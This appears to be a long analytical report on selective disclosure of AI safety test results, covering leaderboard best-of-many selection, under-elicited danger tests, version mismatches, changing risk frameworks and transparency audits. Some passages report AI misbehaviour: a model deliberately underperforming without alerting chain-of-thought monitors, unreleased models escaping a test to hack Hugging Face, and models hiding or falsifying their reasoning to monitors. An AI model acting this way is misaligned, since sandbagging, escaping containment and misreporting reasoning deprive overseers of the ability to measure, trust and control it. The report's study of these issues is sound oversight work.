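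xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, contained results that outsiders would have wanted in July. xAI called the model's biology skills its "area of highest concern". On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the consumer version scored 71%, against 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding errors in biological laboratory protocols, it scored 44%, against 38.4% for experts. xAI noted that such scores measure knowledge and do not necessarily mean more risk, and it had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. The public could not read the scores or a description of the filters for six weeks.

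xAI described its Grok 4 results as covering the versions "now available" to customers and did not date the tests, so these may not be the results that Hendrycks had in mind in July. The publication date is also slightly uncertain, because TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had still not released a safety report, nine days after the date on the model card. Going by Hendrycks's account, xAI had dangerous-capability results at launch and withheld them. Those results probably already showed the model beating experts at virology, because a model is unlikely to gain that much skill in six weeks of adjustments.

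### Llama 3.1

Meta, by contrast, published its safety findings on time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the research paper that accompanied Llama 3.1, includes a trial of whether the model helps people plan chemical or biological attacks. Pairs of participants wrote attack plans, some using only the internet and others also using the model. Meta found that the pairs with the model did not do significantly better.

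The paper leaves out the scores and the number of participants. Without them, readers can't tell whether "no significant uplift" means that the model made little difference or that the trial was too small to detect a large one. Meta must have had these figures to draw its conclusion, but it reported only a summary of the result.

In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy argued that, "as far as we can tell", Meta had tested only the version of Llama 3.1 with safety training. Anyone can download the model, and researchers had removed the safety training from its predecessor, Llama 2, for $200. Testing the protected version therefore reveals little about what a determined attacker could get from the model. If Meta never tested an unprotected version, the proper complaint is about its testing rather than its disclosure.

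Meta's reporting has since become more systematic. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a later model, separately assesses chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control. It also compares the model with Meta's risk thresholds and describes how the company decided to release it.

### Late and disputed reports in 2026

Google and xAI have both moved towards regular publication. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list dates the Gemini 3.8 Flash card 2 September 2026, and Shao (2026) reported in Fortune that Google released the model the same day. The list has no card for the older Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released "as an experimental model only", according to a note on the list. Doshi gave the same reasoning in April 2025, and 2.0 Pro never had the production launch that would have brought a card.

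xAI published cards for Grok 4.20 in April 2026 and Grok 4.5 in July. Having a card does not settle whether the tests match the product. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, and in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the company explains that it tested the single agent unless it states otherwise. If several agents together are more capable, some of the card's scores will understate what customers can do with the product.

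The main dispute of 2026 is about OpenAI's Astra models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Eleven days later, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The group thinks this may violate California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

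The Midas Project's complaint remains an allegation. Outsiders can check whether a document is on OpenAI's website, but they can't tell from its absence whether OpenAI assessed the risk and withheld the findings or hadn't finished the assessment. Unlike the critics of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, who could appeal only to voluntary pledges, the Midas Project could point to a statute.

### Models the companies have not released

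The public can't test an unreleased model and has no launch date from which to measure a delay in publishing its test results. People outside OpenAI and Anthropic learn about the companies' unreleased models mostly from company announcements, incidents, and staff who speak anonymously.

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced mathematical results from models they have not released. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, with help from a research version of Claude. An OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites both as evidence that the public can already see how powerful these models are. The proofs are good evidence of mathematical ability, because mathematicians can check them without access to the models, but they are much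 weaker evidence of what the models could do in a cyberattack. Anthropic has also published some information about risk, in its redacted report of August 2026.

Other information has become public through incidents. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode was public by 24 August 2026, when *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen a safety law it had once opposed. On 9 September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had not applied to the incident.

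The broadest claims come from anonymous sources. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies and published the account on 24 November 2026. These sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They also said that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to the people monitoring them.

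In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies did not dispute the comparison. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills's account draws on two dozen sources, far more than the single employee behind the story of DeepMind's blocked paper, and the mathematical results support the claim that the unreleased models are more capable. The claims about containment are harder to assess. If the sources are right, both companies have test results showing that their best models resist control, but the public has only a general description of those results. The account does not name the tests or give failure rates, so "difficult to contain" could describe a model that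 escaped once in a thousand attempts under deliberately weak security, or one that escaped most of the time. The sources may also have their own motives for speaking, since some want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

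## How can accurate test results give a false picture?

A developer can publish its results on release day, report every figure correctly and still leave readers with the wrong impression. The meaning of a score depends on how many versions of the model the company tried, how hard testers tried to draw out its abilities, whether safeguards were on, which scale the company used, and whether customers get the same version. Companies often make these choices for ordinary engineering reasons.

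### The best of many tries

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

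Each rating rests on a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck. Suppose a company privately submits 27 equally good versions of a model, and the errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution. Any single rating is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the 27 will exceed the true value by about 2.0 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the error. The average excess is about 0.6 with two versions, 1.5 with ten and 2.2 with fifty. If the company publishes only the top rating, that rating overstates how good the model is, even though visitors really did cast the votes behind it.

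Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the unnamed models identified themselves. They found 27 private variants from Meta in March, just before the company released Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google, and 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Companies did not have to publish the ratings of all the variants they tested. The researchers acknowledged that many of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

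How much a company gains from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while their main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. The first result implies that ratings have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily, so their simulation was not evidence about the real site. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an error of about 5 points per rating. With that error, testing 27 equally good variants would have gained Meta about 10 points, enough to win 51% of contests against an equal rival.

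A gain that small can still change a model's rank, because the leaderboard is crowded. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, so the gap was probably due to chance, but a company that can keep the better of two ratings can still gain a higher rank this way.

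The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, both finalists for release. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the two, and a company that releases the better one gives its customers the model voters prefer. LMArena defends private testing on these grounds, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if such testing helps companies meet millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

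This defence works only if the company releases the version that won. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard in early April 2025. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, describes puzzled users who did not find it that good. The leaderboard version differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to please human voters.

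Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores this way. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). It is established that the two versions differed, but not that Meta picked its entry because it scored best of the 27, since Singh and colleagues never saw the private ratings.

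The site has since changed its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after release. These new votes remove the part of the score that was due to luck, because the company hadn't seen them when it chose the winning variant. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard before release must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will sell. Companies may still test several variants, and the losing scores stay private. Singh and colleagues had wanted the site to publish every score permanently.

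A company can also pick the best of several test runs on a single model. OpenAI changed some of the scores in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra within hours of publishing it on 3 September 2026. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The mathematics score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing.

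OpenAI explained that most scores vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some of the corrections helped its rivals, which supports this explanation. The post also included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so a careful reader could tell that OpenAI was reporting peak performance.

### Testing too gently for danger

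Peak performance is also the right measure when testing for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model completes one step of a cyberattack in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail and can truthfully report that result. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. A model that lacks an essential piece of knowledge will fail every time. An average of 5% across many tasks might mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case retrying doesn't help an attacker. Testers can find out only by repeating each task. Retrying is also easier in some fields than in others. An attacker can run hacking code and see within seconds whether it works, but a failed attempt to grow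 a virus could waste weeks and scarce materials. A score from single attempts is therefore likely to understate the danger more in cybersecurity than in biology.

A model's tools can affect its score as much as the number of attempts it gets. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard harness (the software that surrounds a model and supplies its tools) and 99.9% with a more powerful one. A company that tests for dangerous capabilities with only the standard harness could miss much of what a well-equipped attacker could do with the model.

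OpenAI's launch post for Astra contained a similar gap on the company's internal version of ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI changed the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that it might change it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The lower score is more useful to customers, while the higher one is more relevant to anyone worried about theft of the model or what it could do inside OpenAI. There is no sign that the choice affected a safety decision, since OpenAI already rated Sol "High" for cyber capability, the level at which its rules require strong safeguards.

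OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing dangerous capabilities at the highest settings, with the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The company treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. But Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on X that this version of the framework had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI still calls for fine-tuning in its tests when it plans to release a model's weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run and retrain it. A thief who stole the weights of an unreleased model could retrain it too, so tests without fine-tuning might understate what the thief could do.

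A capable model can also mislead its testers by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra discloses that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI stressed that its evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors. The finding still makes a low danger score for such a model less reliable, because reasoning that looks normal no longer shows that the model was trying.

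### Testing one version and selling another

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. At the announcement, chief research officer Mark Chen said o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which no other available model had reached 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested the public version and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

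Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a better harness or let the model compute for longer on each problem, and Chen had said at the time that the score came from "aggressive" computing settings. The two organisations also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI. That difference probably cannot explain the whole gap. If all 180 problems were among the 290, and o3 solved a quarter of the 180 and none of the other 110, it would still have scored about 16%.

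The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the public version did significantly worse on the foundation's reasoning tests. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised o3 for speed, cost and everyday use, and that benchmark scores might differ as a result.

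OpenAI's 25% was therefore probably accurate for the model it tested. The results it published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, though Chen quoted the higher one. Customers who expected the announced performance were disappointed, but the 25% was a better guide than the later score to what OpenAI had in its laboratory in December. If a company runs its danger tests on an early checkpoint and then keeps training, the published results may instead understate the released model's danger.

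Readers in December also did not know that OpenAI owned FrontierMath's 300 core problems, which it had commissioned. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's role. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI as a partner but did not at first explain the ownership or the access. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying, although the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling them.

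Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the institute should have pushed harder to be open from the start. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI's access to the answers does not show that it broke that agreement, and the differences in model and computing power can explain the lower score without a breach. But outsiders did not know they were relying on a verbal promise, and they had reason to think the test was independent.

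### Reporting only how the protected model behaves

A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may be unable to, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. Test results with safeguards in place aren't enough to tell which is true, so they don't show what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI illustrated this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* with four models that were already ageing when they published. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they first used multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, and counted how often each model complied.

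| Model | Correct answers on hazardous chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe if only their compliance rates are compared, but o1 knew far more, so a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker more help. GPT-4o was far more willing to help than o1, yet the two look equally dangerous if only their knowledge is measured. Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept, and multiple-choice questions are a rough measure of the ability to guide someone through making a weapon.

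Companies differed in whether they published results from before safeguards were added (pre-mitigation), after (post-mitigation), or both. According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI reported both for o1. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and Alibaba reported only basic post-mitigation results for Qwen-2.5. Anthropic published pre-mitigation results for Claude 3 and 3.5, from tests of "low-refusal" versions, but not how well the finished safeguards worked. Publishing only pre-mitigation results is more cautious because they show the danger if every safeguard fails, but it can make a well-protected product look riskier than it is. Post-mitigation results are least informative for a model that anyone can download and alter, such as Qwen-2.5.

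OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports both Astra's hacking scores and how often it refused requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. The hacking scores come from a version with the wider access that OpenAI gives for defensive security work. In the jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker could still get through. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Partly for this reason, OpenAI adds filters and account monitoring, and repeated attempts are easier for the monitoring to catch.

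### Changing the scale

A rating such as "below the High threshold" also depends on which risks the company chooses to track. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its four risks. On 15 April 2025, the company removed it from the list, seven weeks after publishing a "medium" persuasion rating for Deep Research. A later system card could accurately report that a model was below High in every tracked category, and a reader who remembered the old list might wrongly assume that this included persuasion.

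OpenAI said publicly that persuasion did not fit its Preparedness Framework, which it had narrowed to severe harms. It defines these as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle the risk by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. These measures address misuse, but they do not provide regular public measurements of how persuasive each new model is.

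The same update moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, because OpenAI said nobody could study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information. OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no part in its operational decisions. That may be true, but outsiders had used the labels to follow a model's progress towards High. Without them, a model can become much more capable while its official status stays the same.

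In 2026, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, this time as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California and European Union rules. The framework sets no levels for manipulation and describes its approach as "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release. The framework also counts an incident as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the meaning of "severe" risk depends on which framework a statement refers to.

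Other developers have also revised their scales. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's version, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. Google DeepMind added it because it thought people could misuse highly manipulative models to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had also updated some of its thresholds by August 2026. Companies have good reason to revise their definitions as they learn more about a danger. But if a model is below the threshold in one report and its successor is below a redefined threshold in the next, the two ratings do not show whether the risk has grown.

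A company can avoid some of this confusion by keeping the old measurements when it publishes new ones. When OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests after Astra's release, it added a note to the main text of the system card and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

Precautionary ratings can also mislead, because a company may give one without establishing that the model has the dangerous ability. In its governance framework, OpenAI explains that some tests can rule out such an ability but cannot prove that a model has it. A model that fails an easy hacking test surely can't break into a hardened system, but passing doesn't show that it can. Once models pass the easy tests, a company may have to choose between costly further testing and treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did the latter in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under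 stricter safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. OpenAI has likewise described a February 2026 model as the first it "treated as" High in cybersecurity.

This is a cautious way to decide on safeguards, but it gives outsiders little information about the model. "Treated as High" could describe a model that was far below the threshold but hard to test, or one that had almost certainly passed it. A company could use the phrase to avoid admitting a dangerous capability, or to make an ordinary model sound formidable, and outsiders could not detect either from the wording alone.

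OpenAI's first rating of Astra was uncertain. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the highest level on its scale. The uncertainty mattered because OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but is unclear about what to do when the company is unsure. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, it still described its evidence as "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By then OpenAI was revising the framework itself, as Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

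On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The definition it quoted was essentially the same as the one from April 2025, so the rating changed because of new evidence rather than a new definition. Astra had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test on recent browser vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, it had also broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

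## How common is selective reporting?

The disputes described so far became public because somebody complained or leaked, so they can't show how often companies report results selectively. Measuring that requires examining many companies by the same method, which several groups have tried to do since late 2025. Their audits show fairly well what developers publish, but very little about what developers leave out.

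### Which tests do companies report?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Seven companies submitted their own answers. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the researchers compiled answers from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

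The final average was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14. These totals are a poor measure of selective disclosure, because only about nine of the indicators concern test results or who ran the tests. The rest cover topics such as training data, energy use and terms of service.

The items on testing are more informative. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results when they released their models, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk test results at release. Google was not among the four, which is consistent with the late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if most companies had run few risk tests.

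Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, shows a similar gap for later models. It records whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine common capability benchmarks and on nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities, such as fairness. Developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results for the capability benchmarks and 5 of 63 for the second group.

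The safety table understates how much companies disclosed. It has no entries for Gemini 3, although Google published a separate report on the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4.1 has none either, although xAI's model card gives results for two of the nine benchmarks, one on hacking and one on hazardous knowledge. Stanford HAI acknowledges that companies test for safety internally but rarely report results on a shared set of benchmarks.

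The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) avoids this problem by looking for any published test of a given risk. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June and covers the main models of nine companies. For its dangerous capabilities indicator, the institute recorded what each company had published about five risks.

| Company and model | Chemical and biological | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation | Grade for risk assessment |
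|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | – | One score, not presented as a risk test | – | – | – | F |
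| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | – | – | – | – | – | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | – | – | – | – | – | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | – | – | – | – | – | F |

The grades in the last column cover each company's risk assessment as a whole, not just this indicator. Members of a seven-person expert panel assigned them using six indicators, which they weighted as they saw fit. A "yes" can stand for very different amounts of work. Anthropic's entry on cyber risk includes an attempt to attack a version of the Firefox browser and a network simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, while xAI's consists of two standard benchmarks.

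A dash, like the "None" for DeepSeek's R1 in the institute's 2025 comparison, can mean that the company ran no test, that it kept the result private, or that the institute's researchers missed a published result. When Wan and colleagues compared their own searches with those of their AI agent, they found that both had missed information. For each company, the agent found extra information on 8 to 17 indicators and missed information on 4 to 16.

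### How much do companies explain?

*STREAM*, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, sets out what readers need to know to interpret a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* uses it to judge the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report satisfied each item fully, partly or not at all. They then settled disagreements with a third analyst's help and invited the companies to object.

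The checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 items that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Even a report combining the best entries from all three companies would have left seven items entirely unsatisfied.

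| What STREAM asks a report to state | What the three reports contained |
|---|---|
| **Relevance:** the threat, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with its answer | No report gave a sample question |
| **Test design:** the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and who or what graded the answers | OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed the test on laboratory protocols |
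| **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active, and the methods used to draw out its abilities | No report described its methods in full |
| **Performance:** typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | On a virology test that all three companies used, only Google gave labelled margins of error |
| **Comparison:** human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another yardstick | On the same test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores and Google did not |
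| **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, predictions, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements | No report stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion |

Missing details can change how dangerous a model looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When the researchers added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Leaving out the experts' scores made Google's results harder to interpret, but it didn't conceal anything, since the scores were available in other publications.

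The researchers deliberately chose three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so a typical report from that period was probably less detailed. Their comparison leaves out trials with human participants and attempts by experts to provoke dangerous answers, which can matter more than benchmarks. It may also be out of date, because the researchers had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

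Few companies publish enough for outsiders to repeat a test. Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs and IBM shared the code and prompts for their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, which would show whether a model could have memorised the answers.

### Are companies disclosing less?

The average score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes to the index could explain much of that fall. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made some of the others stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have.

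The sample also changed. Seven companies submitted their own reports in 2025, down from 14, and four of the 13 companies scored were new to the index. Among companies scored in both years, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The newcomers don't affect these drops, but the new questions may partly explain them. Some information did disappear. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

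In Stanford HAI's survey, the co-chairs write that frontier labs "are disclosing less". The survey's chapter on responsible AI cites a fall in the Transparency Index, so the survey and the index should not count as independent evidence of a decline.

The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, which makes its results easier to compare over time. Of the eight companies it had graded before, four received a lower overall grade in July 2026 and one received a higher one. But the overall grades also reflect lobbying, whistleblower protections and harm to users, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean less disclosure.

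Public documents may also be a shrinking part of what companies share. Companies increasingly share information privately, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. A company could therefore give governments more test results while its score in an audit of public documents fell.

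### The unknown number of tests

All these audits start from what companies have published. Suppose two companies publish identical reports, each listing ten tests on which its model stayed below the danger threshold.

- **Company A** ran those ten tests and no others.
- **Company B** ran 40 tests, and its model crossed the threshold on 12 of them. The company published ten of the other 28 results.

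An auditor who had only the reports would have to give developers A and B the same score, even though A withheld nothing and B withheld every result that would have worried a reader.

Readers could also make the same mistaken calculation from the reports. If a model crossed the threshold on 30% of such tests, ten independent tests would all come out below it only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A reader who assumed the report was complete could reasonably conclude that the true rate was lower than 30%, even though company B found a rate of exactly 30%.

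Company B is not necessarily acting in bad faith, because some of its 30 unpublished tests may have used faulty software or an early checkpoint. The number of unpublished tests matters less than why the company left them out and whether their results differ from the published ones.

None of the 100 indicators in the Transparency Index or the 28 items in STREAM covers how many tests a company ran. STREAM does cover the number of runs, but only for reported tests. It also covers whether the company recorded in advance what evidence would change its conclusion. Such a record would make it harder to reinterpret a bad result, but would not reveal whether the company had left any results out.

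The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. But it goes beyond its evidence when it states that no company conducts human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm, for the models it assessed. Anthropic listed the kinds of test it used on Opus 4.7, and uplift trials were not among them. For the other companies, the institute found only that their documents did not mention such trials, so some may have run them and kept the results private.

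Companies often report their assessments in little detail, and they publish much more about what their models can do than about the risks. Nobody outside the companies has a full list of the tests they ran, so outsiders cannot tell how often unfavourable results are withheld.

### What could reveal the missing tests?

Leaks are the most direct source, but they usually concern a single result or dispute. For example, the anonymous employee who described a blocked paper at Google DeepMind did not indicate how many similar papers the company had allowed. A leaked list of every test run on one model, with results, would be far more useful than another anecdote.

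Lawsuits can force companies to produce internal documents, and Elon Musk's has already made many of OpenAI's public. Wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google could also bring safety testing into evidence. Logs from a company's testing software would be especially valuable because they might record runs that nobody wrote up. But courts usually limit such requests to material relevant to the case, so a suit about self-harm might reveal nothing about weapons tests.

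Outsiders can also repeat published tests. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested that the newer model was no better. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder version in which a model had to identify every correct answer instead of just one. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The case shows that a second test can change the impression given by an accurate score. It is not evidence of cherry-picking, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

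Retesting many models could show whether companies often publish the best of several scores. If they do, independent testers would tend to get lower ones. A single lower score, like the one Epoch AI obtained for o3, can have other causes, but a consistent gap across dozens of models would be hard to explain by chance. Retesting can't uncover a test that a company never mentioned, though.

Researchers measured selective reporting of drug trials by comparing the files that companies gave regulators with the articles in medical journals. The same comparison could provide the missing count for AI if regulators received a complete list of each company's tests, including those it did not plan to publish, and let researchers see it.

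## What does a developer gain by choosing what to disclose?

Without a full list of a developer's tests, readers have to decide what a missing result means. Economists have studied this problem since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that hiding results should not work, because the audience will take silence as bad news.

### Why silence should fail, and why it often works

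Suppose the quality scores of AI models run evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, publishing it costs nothing, and nobody can lie. Buyers pay more for better models. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would expect the average score of 50, so any developer scoring above 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then know that the silent developers all scored below 50, and would expect 25 from them. Developers scoring between 25 and 50 would then publish, lowering the expectation to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer scoring 0 had no reason to publish.

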